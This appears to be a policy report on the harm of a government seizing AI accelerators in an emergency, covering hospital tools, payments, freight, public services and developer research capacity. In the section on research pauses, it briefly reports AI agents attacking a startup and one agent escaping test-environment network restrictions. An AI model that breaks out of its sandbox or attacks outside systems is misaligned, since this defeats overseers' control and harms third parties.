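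The many tools that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, vary in quality. According to Sánchez, an outside check found that one tool, which the records supplier Epic sold to hundreds of American hospitals, missed two-thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Patients would lose little if it stopped. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports a better result from a trial with 598 emergency patients, which combined an alert with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The typical wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent more of the following month alive and out of the hospital. Scientific American describes a study at five Johns Hopkins sites in which the use of a warning system coincided with nearly 20% fewer sepsis deaths, but the study didn't assign patients at random.

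The largest apparent benefit comes from an 11-hospital group in New Jersey. After it introduced Epic's Deterioration Index, a score that estimates which inpatients are about to get much worse, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, according to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*. That is 45 fewer deaths per 1,000 high-risk patients, three times the ransomware figure. An official who put that figure into the formula would conclude that taking accelerators from this group would greatly harm patients.

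That would be wrong for two reasons. RWJBarnabas Health also trained its staff and set up teams to respond to the alerts, and it credits the combination, so some of the benefit might remain without the score. More importantly, the score doesn't need accelerators. The Hospitalist describes it as an ordinal logistic regression, a simple weighted formula much like the APACHE IV risk score. Most early-warning scores in use come from the same kind of formula, according to *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*. The newer score that paper presents uses decision trees, which also need little computing power.

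The evidence that language models, which do need accelerators, save lives is much weaker. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and Quintero, 2026) tested one that read patients' records and told doctors how well their sepsis care met an official standard. Clinical Trials Arena reports that compliance was 82.9% with the feedback and 70.1% without it, but that deaths within 30 days did not differ significantly. With only 301 patients, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

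The tools with the best evidence of saving lives seem mostly to be small ones that eviction would leave running, while the tools that would stop mostly save staff time. This is the main reason to expect the harm to fall between the bounds, usually nearer the lower one. The pattern may not last. Sánchez describes a trial in which GPT-4 didn't improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 working alone scored far higher than the doctors did. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and if doctors have since learned to use much better models for diagnosis, losing those models would do more harm than the older trials suggest.

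### Whether staff can still do without the AI

Trials of AI tools compare them with staff who are used to working without AI. A hospital that loses its AI tool has to fall back on its staff, who may be less capable after a few years of relying on the tool, or fewer in number.

The best evidence on doctors' skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can point out growths that might turn into cancer. Sánchez reports that doctors at four Polish centers, when working without AI, found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before the centers introduced the tool and in 22.4% afterwards. All 19 doctors were experienced. But the study covered only three months before the change and three months after, and the patients may have differed between the two periods.

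Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, ran a test closer to eviction. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed colonoscopies without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The less experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 31.9% of patients before they had AI, 39.5% with it, and 36.3% after it was taken away. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the last rate was about the same as the first. The experienced doctors' results barely changed. On this evidence, doctors who lose the tool lose its benefit but perform no worse than they did before they had it.

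The Norwegian trial is the better guide to eviction because it followed the same doctors through an actual withdrawal. Its weakness is that the less experienced doctors had averaged fewer than a hundred examinations each with AI, and three of the seven did fewer than 30 after losing it. Doctors who train with AI from their first day could find it much harder to work without it.

Staffing may matter more than skill. In the Swedish screening trial, AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If a program then employed fewer radiologists, going back to the old method would give those who remained 79% more to read. They might manage that for a week, but probably not for three months. The trial's comparison with usual care understates the harm in such a program, which no longer has the staff to provide that care.

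### What would push the harm upward

Patients are in the most danger if a hospital's records system freezes without its AI model, or if an order takes ordinary servers as well as accelerators. Either would leave the hospital in much the same position as a ransomware attack. Hospitals can test for freezing by blocking the connection to the model on a quiet night and checking whether the charts still open.

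The harm to patients also grows the longer hospitals go without the computing capacity. When screening is postponed, doctors find cancers later, and staff who are covering for missing tools get tired and make mistakes. Hospitals recovered from ransomware within three weeks, but a government might need the accelerators for months.

The crisis itself could weaken the fallbacks. If rogue AI systems had already shut down a hospital's ordinary computers, or if the emergency had filled its beds, the staff would have little time to take over the missing tools' work. The formula should include only the additional deaths caused by taking the accelerators, not deaths that the attack would have caused anyway.

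### The formula for one hospital group

Suppose a government takes the accelerators that run the cloud tools of ten hypothetical hospitals for two weeks, or 336 hours. Each hospital admits 182 patients a week, which was the average for the Californian hospitals in the week before they were attacked, according to Gotkine. Together, the ten hospitals admit about 11 patients an hour and 3,640 over the two weeks. If the average stay is five days, they have about 1,300 inpatients at any time.

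To get an upper bound, we can apply the ransomware study's rate of 14 extra deaths per 1,000 to the 1,300 patients in hospital at the start, which gives 18 deaths. If everyone admitted during the two weeks faced the same added risk, there would be another 51, for a total of about 70. That total is probably too high even for a ransomware attack, because many of the group's patients would be younger than the Medicare patients in the study.

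The estimate for eviction covers each tool separately. It assumes that 1,000 of the group's outpatient clinicians have a note-writing tool and that eight stroke patients need a clot removed during the two weeks. For discharge summaries, it reuses the guesses of 2% and 90% from the earlier example.

| Tool | People affected | Added harm per person | Share no fallback covers | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
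| Deterioration score | None, because it runs on ordinary processors | – | – | None |
| Note-writing | 1,000 clinicians | About one visit lost in two weeks | 1 | 980 visits postponed |
| Discharge summaries | 3,640 patients | Medication error in 2% | 0.1 | 7 medication errors |
| Stroke alert | 8 patients | 11 minutes' delay | 1 | 8 patients treated later |
| Heart-trace warnings | 3,640 patients | 7 deaths per 1,000 | 1 | 25 deaths |

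All the deaths in the table come from losing the heart-trace warnings, and that estimate is very uncertain, because the trial is consistent with anywhere from about 2 to 47 deaths. The estimate also assumes that the group uses the warnings for every patient it admits and that the software runs on cloud accelerators. If it runs on a computer in the hospital instead, which may well be powerful enough, the estimate falls to zero.

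An official with only an hour for this group should therefore use it to find out where the heart-trace software runs. If it runs in the cloud, the government could leave it running and lose almost no computing capacity, since reading 11 heart traces an hour would probably not keep a single accelerator busy.

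## Estimating the harm to payments, freight and public services

When a bank, freight company or benefits office loses its AI tools, most of the damage is lost money and time. Officials can measure much of this damage in dollars, which they couldn't do with the deaths and postponed appointments in the hospital estimates. The electricity industry has long estimated the dollar cost of power cuts, because its planners have to decide how much to spend on preventing them.

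### The value of lost load

The value of lost load is what users would pay to avoid losing a unit of supply, usually a megawatt-hour of electricity. It is far higher than the price they normally pay. In a 2013 study for the British government and energy regulator, London Economics estimated it at about £17,000 per megawatt-hour for households and small businesses at peak times on winter weekdays, roughly 300 times the wholesale price.

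Economists can ask customers what they would pay, divide the value of a company's output by the electricity it uses, or look at what customers spend on backup generators. All three methods would work for AI capacity, where a contract with a second AI provider would take the place of the generator. The calculation for an evicted workload would be:

Value of lost load per accelerator-hour = (losses during the interruption − losses made up afterwards) ÷ accelerator-hours removed

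Suppose a payments company screens for fraud on ten accelerators. Without them, it falls back on fixed rules. Each hour, these block an extra 100 valid payments, at a cost of $20 each, and let through an extra $4,000 of fraud. Customers who try again later make up $1,000 of the hourly loss, leaving a net loss of $5,000 an hour, or $500 per accelerator-hour. Now suppose a developer loses 1,000 accelerators for a day, which delays a product by a day and costs the developer $96,000, or $4 per accelerator-hour.

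These numbers are invented, and real ones would depend on how much capacity the government takes and when. If the government took only two of the payments company's ten accelerators at a quiet hour, the other eight might handle every payment with no loss. A single average for each company would hide this variation.

The method also leaves out some of the worst harm. Officials could put a price on deaths, as safety regulators do, but they would probably make better decisions if they saw deaths listed separately. Willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. A family waiting for its first benefit payment can't offer much to keep the agency's document reader running, however badly the family needs the payment.

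Loss of trust is hard to price because it comes later. Customers who can't reach their bank for two days during a national emergency may move their savings, and if enough of them do, the bank is in trouble in a way that no survey about outages would have picked up. Such surveys also miss knock-on failures, because a payments company would pay to avoid its own losses but not those of the shops that use it.

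### A shipping company without computers

Knock-on losses can be larger than the original ones, as they were after the June 2017 cyberattack on the Danish shipping company Maersk and several other firms. The malware, NotPetya, wiped computers across Maersk's network within hours. The company's booking website went down, and 17 of its 76 port terminals had trouble moving containers. Maersk reinstalled about 4,000 servers and 45,000 office computers in ten days. Its chairman later said that staff handled about 80% of the usual volume by hand during that time. Maersk put its loss at $250–300 million.

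*Pirates without borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2023) found that customers of the companies NotPetya hit directly lost, in total, about four times as much as those companies did. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. An official who asked only a freight company what an outage would cost it might therefore count only about a fifth of the total loss.

Maersk lost nearly all its ordinary computers, so its case is an upper bound for freight, much as ransomware is for hospitals. A shipping company that lost only its accelerators might lose the tool that drafts customs declarations, but it would still have its bookings, cargo lists and terminal software. The multiple of four may not apply either, because customers can often keep their factories running when paperwork is a few hours late. However, Maersk's staff in 2017 still knew how to work with paper and telephones,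 and a company that has automated its paperwork since then may have fewer people who do.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The best-known estimates of what a cloud failure costs come from the October 2025 fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which affected far more than AI. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) puts US companies' losses at $500–650 million. Parametrix monitors cloud services directly, so it can time outages well, but the dollar figure is an estimate and the company sells insurance against outages. CyberCube, which analyzes cyber risk for insurers, gave a preliminary range of $38–581 million for insured losses. That range is too wide to be much of a check on Parametrix's figure, and insurers pay only part of what companies lose, partly because most cyber policies don't cover the first 8 to 12 hours of an outage.

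The disruption began with a small fault. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two automated programs got out of step and erased the internal address of a database that many other services rely on. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but by then the system that manages Amazon's servers had such a large backlog that it could make no progress, and engineers had no established procedure for recovering it. The disruption lasted about 14.5 hours in total.

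Servers that were already running kept running throughout, but attempts to start new ones failed for much of the day, with some customers getting an error message about insufficient capacity. Parametrix found that transport, trading and logistics companies suffered most because they needed extra servers for the morning rush, while companies with a fixed set of servers had less trouble after the first phase. An eviction would instead remove servers that are running, but customers who tried to move elsewhere would then need to start new ones and would have the same difficulty.

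The outage also disrupted telephone call centers, a common fallback when online services fail. Many companies run their call centers on an Amazon service called Connect. During the outage, callers heard busy tones or silence, and some staff couldn't sign in. A bank that plans to replace its chatbot with a telephone line should check whether both run in the same cloud. Taking only accelerators should leave the line working, unless the call center uses AI to answer and route calls.

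Parametrix divides the October outage into phases of 2.6 and 7.5 hours, so its estimate works out at about $50–65 million an hour. Nobody knows how much of that loss an accelerator-only eviction would cause, but even a small share could add up over a long eviction. If it were a twentieth, which is a guess, a two-week eviction would cost $0.8–1.1 billion, more than the whole outage. The actual cost could be well below that, because companies would adapt during the two weeks.

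### The strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026

The closest wartime case lasted much longer. In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. Cloud companies divide each region into separate sites that can take over from one another. This works when one site fails, but the strikes disabled two of the three UAE sites at once, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026).

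Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's mobile app and contact center were down for 48 hours, but its branches, cash machines, web banking and corporate systems kept working (Khan, 2026, *ADCB restores digital banking services after 48-hour disruption*). First Abu Dhabi Bank, Emirates NBD and Emirates Islamic also had interruptions, which banks described as intermittent (The National, *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services*). So customers lost convenient ways of banking, but many could still get cash.

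It isn't certain that the strikes caused the banks' problems. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank gave no cause, and The National called the connection unclear at the time. The UAE normally requires banks to keep customer data in the country, but within about ten days its central bank was temporarily letting them use foreign data centers, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). This is the best evidence of a connection, because the central bank would have had little reason to allow it if the banks had been managing with data centers in the UAE.

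Companies without such restrictions moved faster. The ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and the trading app Sarwa were working again within days, according to EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*. Many of the displaced services moved to other Amazon regions in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM moved its own website too, but it couldn't access files stored before the strikes and had to restore the missing data by hand from copies in its office.

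Christian describes government agencies, healthcare providers and financial firms that had to endure the outage because they couldn't legally move their data abroad. The central bank's permission presumably eased this restriction for the banks. A government planning an eviction could prepare similar waivers in advance, since a bank that must wait a week for permission suffers a week of harm caused by the wait rather than by a shortage of computers.

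The data centers took far longer to recover than the services. Amazon first said that restoring power and connectivity would take at least a day. At the end of April it warned that recovery would take several more months, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026). By then a second site in Bahrain had failed and taken the whole region offline. In September Amazon gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or at one of the three UAE sites, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). It was still working on the other two UAE sites. Most customers had moved by then, so they stopped losing hours of service when it restarted elsewhere, months before anyone could repair the buildings.

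A planned eviction would be less disruptive because customers would have advantages that Careem's engineers lacked. The government could give them notice, even if only a few hours, so they could save their work. Their stored data and ordinary servers would stay where they were.

But Careem had other capacity to move to. If a disaster removes 2% of a provider's capacity, the remaining 98% can take over the work as long as it has about 2% to spare. If a government takes 60%, the remaining 40% would have to carry two and a half times its usual load. Even the Gulf strikes caused some strain. CIO Insider's *AWS and Microsoft Azure to Transfer Workloads to India and Singapore* (2026) reports that cloud companies urgently looked for capacity in four Indian cities, mainly for banking customers. Accelerators would be harder to find than ordinary servers. In Haranas (2026), *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’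 Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, the head of a company that works with Amazon says inference capacity is already scarce.

Mixing defense with commercial work in a data center may also expose the commercial users to attack. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US military runs some of its workloads on AWS, and that an Iranian news agency said Iran had chosen the Bahrain site because of such links. Amazon declined to comment on the claim. If the claim is true, a bank that keeps its share of a data center after the government has taken the rest may still lose service in an attack on the building.

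### When only the AI fails

All these events disrupted ordinary computing as well as AI, so they are a poor guide to the loss of AI alone. AI services quite often fail on their own. The internet-testing company Ookla counted 51 days of notable disruption in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6 a year earlier, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. Ookla based its count on complaints that Americans made to its website Downdetector about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot.

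A day counts if a service gets more than ten times its own median number of daily complaints. The totals for each service (39 for Claude, 7 for Gemini, 3 for Copilot and 2 for ChatGPT) add up to exactly 51, so a day on which two services failed would apparently count twice. Fast growth may also inflate the count, because a service that is gaining users will pass the threshold more easily if the median covers a long period. Complaints about Claude in March were three times February's level, but growth on that scale can't explain a tenfold jump in a single day.

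By Anthropic's own figures, its interface for software companies was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, which amounts to roughly 20 hours of disruption (Uptime Institute, *As AI models improve, availability lags behind*, 2026). A company that relied on this interface had therefore already experienced something like a short eviction from computing capacity, perhaps several times.

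Almost nothing is known about the harm these failures caused. The complaints show that people noticed, but a student who can't finish an essay counts the same as a claims office that can't read its mail, and automated calls to a model can fail without anyone filing a complaint. Most of the failures were presumably short enough for people to wait or switch to a rival chatbot. If so, a great many people lost a few minutes each, and no company has much reason to add up those losses. A firm that suffered serious harm might prefer not to disclose it.

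Researchers could measure much of this harm before a crisis by comparing blocked payments or border delays during AI outages with those in the same hours of other weeks. This comparison would work because the timing of an AI outage has little to do with how busy a particular bank or customs office is that day. The ransomware research on hospitals used a similar method. The results would cover only losses of AI lasting a few hours, but they would replace several guesses in the fraud example above.

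Switching to a rival AI service doesn't always work, because rivals can fail at the same time. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down on the morning of September 3, 2026. Single outages are common. It was unusual for all three services to fail at once, but this would be normal after a large eviction.

### The federal government's withdrawal of Anthropic's models

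Government offices have been ordered to give up an AI supplier once, on February 27, 2026, when President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. The company had refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department and similar agencies got six months to phase the models out, and the Pentagon later allowed for longer exemptions where a critical mission had no workable alternative.

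Civilian agencies found substitutes quickly. The State Department switched its internal chatbot to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model then almost a year old, and the health department pointed its staff to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. A chatbot that helps staff draft and summarize documents is fairly easy to replace, because the new model only has to do roughly the same job.

Military users found it harder to switch models. The United States and Israel began attacking Iran the day after the order, and Kahn cites reports that American forces used Claude in the strikes to make intelligence assessments, choose targets and simulate battles. Software that feeds a model's answers into other systems needs testing before anyone can swap the model, and on a classified network the replacement also needs approval. The users with the most urgent work therefore got the most time to switch. An official planning an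 eviction might also have to give such users the most time, or else exempt them.

In late March, a federal judge in California blocked the order while Anthropic's lawsuit continued. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate Pentagon decision that labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Civilian agencies could then use Anthropic's models again, but the company remained shut out of defense contracts. Agencies that had switched in March may have wondered whether to switch back, a harm that no estimate of lost computing would include.

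The case is a poor guide to the harm of an eviction, because the order removed one company's models but took no one's accelerators. OpenAI and Google had capacity for the new users. There seems to be no public estimate of the staff time the switch took or the delays it caused the public. The case does give some idea of how long it takes to change models when capacity is plentiful: days for an office chatbot, and up to six months or more for a military system.

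### How the harm grows with time

The table shows what the public might lose if a government took the accelerators behind these services. Cells marked "evidence" draw on the events above, all of which differ from an eviction in some way. Cells marked "judgment" cover losses with no close precedent.

| Time without AI | Payments | Freight | Public services |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | Some valid payments blocked and a little more fraud (judgment) | Little, except for fresh goods waiting at a border (judgment) | Little, because staff can wait (judgment) |
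| A day | At worst, apps and phone lines fail while cash machines and branches work (evidence) | At worst, online bookings stop and some terminals slow down (evidence) | Documents pile up, and telephone lines get busier (judgment) |
| A week | Most services recover if there is capacity elsewhere (evidence); if not, fraud losses mount (judgment) | At worst, about a fifth of volume lost (evidence) | Office chatbots replaced if other models are available (evidence); if not, first benefit payments late (judgment) |
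| A month | Tired reviewers miss more fraud, and some customers leave (judgment) | Customs delays reach factories and shops (judgment) | Long waits for new claimants (judgment) |

The evidence on payments comes from the Gulf, and the evidence on freight comes from Maersk. Both cases involved the loss of ordinary computers, so an eviction should do less harm over the same period. The evidence on public services comes from the switch away from Anthropic. Agencies had plenty of alternatives then, so an eviction could do more harm. There is no evidence on the effects of a whole month without AI, although a month may be closer to how long a government would need the capacity.

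The last row could be much worse than the first because total delay may grow faster than the length of the outage. Suppose a benefits office receives 1,000 documents a day and its staff can read only 700 without AI. The backlog grows by 300 a day. After one day, staff take less than half a day to reach a new document. After 20 working days, the backlog is 6,000 and they take almost nine days. An outage 20 times as long causes about 400 times as much total delay, because more people are waiting and each of them waits longer.

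The waiting also continues after the AI comes back. If the office can then read 1,300 documents a day, it cuts the backlog by 300 a day and needs another 20 working days to catch up. A value of lost load based on a one-day outage would miss nearly all of this waiting, so officials should ask each service for separate estimates for a day, a week and a month.

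## Finding capacity that can be taken with little harm

Officials could avoid most of this harm by first taking capacity that nobody outside an AI company is waiting on. The largest block is probably the computing that AI developers use for their own research. Losing it would delay future models, but every product already on sale could keep running.

### Who uses the accelerators

Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide at the end of 2025. It started from the 20 million or so that chipmakers had sold and assumed that chips take three months to install. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five large American developers were using at that time, for research and customers combined.

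| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Some of these estimates are much firmer than others. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers could draw 1.9 gigawatts, which analysts can convert into a number of chips, and a separate calculation from its spending gives almost the same number. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the Anthropic estimate relies mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for investors. For DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to guess how the parent companies divide their chips between the AI lab and everything else.

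The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the world total. In 2025 OpenAI divided its capacity roughly evenly between research, which includes training, and inference for customers. If the other four did the same, the five together used about 3.1 million H100-equivalents, or 19% of the world total, for research. A government could have taken all of that capacity without cutting off any customers.

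The even split is only an assumption for the other four, and the limited evidence suggests it understates how much they use for research. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training in 2025. DeepMind may have used around 1 million of its 1.58 million H100-equivalents for research, though Epoch AI considers the evidence weak. If DeepMind used 1 million and Anthropic used two-thirds of its capacity for research, the total rises to 3.5 million, or 22%.

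Errors in the estimates matter more. An even split would give 13% of the world total if all five developers were at the bottom of their ranges, and 27% if all were at the top. Both are unlikely, because all five estimates would have to be wrong in the same direction.

These figures are also a year old. World capacity grew about 2.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so it may now be around 40 million H100-equivalents. The developers' share has probably grown, since OpenAI alone planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026, to $50 billion. But they also have more customers to serve. Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, so research may now take up less than half of its capacity.

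The 19% is a share of world capacity, but a government can take only the capacity within its reach, so a national plan needs a national figure. If the United States has three-quarters of the world's capacity and all of the five developers' research chips, their research makes up about a quarter of American nominal compute.

### Halting research

Denain and Wu (2026) found in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the training runs that produced released models took about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. At two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, they took 12% and 23%. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and models that the companies never released. An official who wants the full 19% would have to stop all of this, including hundreds of small jobs that few people outside the company know about.

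How much capacity is freed by stopping a single training run also depends on when it is stopped. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for between three and five and a half months of 2024. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 100,000 to just under 400,000 that year, so the run must have occupied a large part of it. Ordering a stop to that run a few months later would have freed almost nothing.

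OpenAI has voluntarily halted frontier research twice in 2026. The first halt followed a July incident in which its AI agents attacked the startup Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models the company meant to release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

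On September 25, OpenAI announced its second pause, which covered training and evaluation of its newest models (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Five days earlier, an agent had got past the network restrictions in a test environment and reached an outside chatbot. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to software companies kept working throughout the pause. This is the best available evidence that a developer can stop its most advanced research without its customers losing service.

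OpenAI says the security work around the first pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". During the second pause, OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped, and it planned to start a new one. There seems to be no public estimate of what either pause cost in dollars. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 goes to research, research computing for the two weeks of the first pause cost about $960 million. The actual loss was probably smaller, because only part of the research stopped and researchers may have used some of the chips for other work.

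Anthropic's delay was longer but less disruptive, because the run had not begun. In late November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of its next model would start at least six weeks late, in January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers kept the existing models and the company moved more than 100 technical staff from research and inference to safety projects. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

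A developer that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors. If a government stopped research at all five American companies at once, they would keep their positions relative to one another, which would avoid much of this harm. They would still lose ground to Chinese developers, whose models Amodei estimates are, in most cases, no more than 6 to 12 months behind. A six-month halt could therefore use up most of the American lead, which a government that cares about the lead would consider a serious harm.

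Neither company handed its chips to anyone else, so the pauses don't show how quickly a developer could clear its machines for a new user. The pauses were also short. Nobody has tried stopping a large developer's research for several months, and during a stop that long some researchers might leave for companies abroad that still had chips.

### Advertisements and social media feeds

Google and Meta also use accelerators to choose which advertisements and posts people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had 1.72 million H100-equivalents of its own running at the end of 2025 and that its AI lab used about 52% of them. Meta used the other 0.8 million mostly to choose advertisements and posts. Google had about 3.4 million running, half of them for its cloud business. DeepMind probably used 57% of the other half, which leaves 0.7 million for Google's remaining internal work.

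Together that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 10% of the world total. The estimate is rough because neither company publishes the split and Meta's lab could have used anywhere from a third to four-fifths of Meta's chips.

Without the accelerators, the companies could use simpler software that shows the newest posts first and chooses advertisements based on the page they appear on. Meta sells more than $200 billion of advertising a year, or about $23 million an hour. If simpler software cost it a tenth of that revenue, which is a guess, the loss would be just under $3 per H100-equivalent for each hour. That is close to the $4 for the delayed product in the earlier invented example and far below the $500 for the payments company's fraud screening.

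However, an order for "everything except cloud customers and the AI lab" would go too far. Google's remaining internal work includes self-driving cars, maps and translation, and people fleeing a disaster might badly need maps and translation. Meta may also use some of these accelerators to detect scams, which tend to increase in an emergency. Officials would have to name the advertising and feed systems in the order.

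### Chatbots, coding agents and work that can wait

The remaining half of the developers' capacity serves customers, but public data don't show how much of it serves critical ones. The available figures count tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, but don't show what the tokens were used for. *Exponential View*, a technology newsletter, estimates that all providers together process about 5 billion tokens a second, and Google reports 1.2 billion a second on its own services. Nobody seems to have published separate figures for hospitals, banks or government offices.

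At the high end of the earlier estimate, writing notes for American hospitals needs 1,650 accelerators. A hundred services of that size would need 165,000, or about 5% of the capacity that the five developers use for customers. The true share could be several times larger, but by this rough estimate most of the developers' inference is for less urgent uses.

Cutting free chatbots could harm some patients and small clinics, even though many of OpenAI's users, who number around a billion, are asking for recipes or help with homework. Some patients use free chatbots to find out whether a symptom is serious, and some small clinics use a free account to translate instructions or draft a referral letter. The provider can't easily identify these users, because a clinic's account looks like any other, and the hospital surveys don't cover them.

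Cutting off ordinary chat would also free less capacity than its number of users suggests. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which make up about 40% of world capacity, could generate 20 billion tokens a second if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, on short requests. All of Google's services generate perhaps 130 million tokens a second, so they would need less than 1% of those chips. Real services need spare chips for busy hours, and some use larger models, but even ten times as many chips would be a small part of the world's stock.

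Long jobs take far more capacity. If each request makes the model read 128,000 tokens instead of 8,000 before writing an answer of the same length, the same chips can write only 500 million tokens a second, so each answer takes about 40 times as much capacity. Coding agents, which may read thousands of lines of a program before changing one, often work this way. An official could free more capacity by suspending some of these jobs than by turning away a much larger number of people with short questions.

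Many long jobs can also wait. A company adding a feature to its software or summarizing ten years of old contracts may not mind getting the result two days later. Anthropic has reduced customers' limits at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times, which suggests that at least some are willing to shift their work. But some coding agents will be repairing the security flaws that the attackers are exploiting, and officials should leave those running.

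Delaying jobs, unlike cancelling them, frees capacity only until the jobs run. If a provider moves jobs from the afternoon to the night, it frees accelerators in the afternoon but uses them at night instead. That helps a defender who needs extra capacity for a few hours. If the defender needs it day and night for two months, the provider would have to cancel the jobs or leave them in a queue until the crisis ends.

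### Smaller models, slower answers and lower limits

A provider could free capacity without cutting a customer off by moving the customer to a smaller model, which needs fewer accelerators for the same number of answers.

Prices give a rough idea of the saving. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 cost $4 per million output tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much. Part of that gap is profit, and Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI keeps about half of its price while Kimi sells close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 about 3.75 times as expensive to run. Kimi K2.6 scored close to GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and GPT-5 came out eight months before GPT-5.5. Customers who switched from GPT-5.5 to Kimi K2.6 would have gone back to roughly the AI of the previous summer, which most of them had managed with at the time. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the choice is probably similar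 now.

Suppose a provider uses 1,000 accelerators to serve its customers and switches some customers to a smaller model of its own, with the same saving. The division of requests below is invented.

| Requests | Accelerators before | Change | Accelerators after | Freed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical services | 100 | None | 100 | 0 |
| Routine questions and writing | 600 | Smaller model | 160 | 440 |
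| Difficult coding and analysis | 300 | Limits cut by a third | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 460 | 540 |

The provider gives up more than half of its accelerators, but every customer still has some service. If all five developers could do the same, they would free about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10% of the world total, in addition to their research capacity. They would free less if they already send easy requests to small models, as some probably do.

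The provider could also pack more requests onto each chip, which makes every answer slower. In Epoch AI's calculation for a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, before allowing for real-world inefficiencies, doubling the number of simultaneous users from 435 to 870 raises total output by two-thirds, while each answer takes only a fifth longer. Output rises because each reading of the model from memory serves every user on the rack. The work of two half-full racks would then fit on 1.2 racks, which frees 40% of the chips. Above about 870 users, the rack can't calculate any faster, so adding more users only makes people wait longer.

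The method therefore works best during quiet hours or with a provider that promises fast answers. A provider already short of chips has probably packed its racks as full as it can.

Smaller models make more mistakes, and a bank's software may depend on the exact format of the old model's answers, so the table leaves critical services on the large model. The federal government's switch away from Anthropic's models took days for office chatbots, but military users were given months. A smaller model from the same developer should be easier to adopt than a competitor's, but providers should still test it with their customers before a crisis.

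### When displaced users have nowhere to go

Taking capacity with little harm would be easier if the market had idle chips. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for inference grows about 3.4 times a year, while several rough measures of demand grow about tenfold. The 30% rise in rental prices in 2026 is consistent with this gap, as are the usage limits and blocked tools that developers describe in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan in September so that it could keep serving existing ones.

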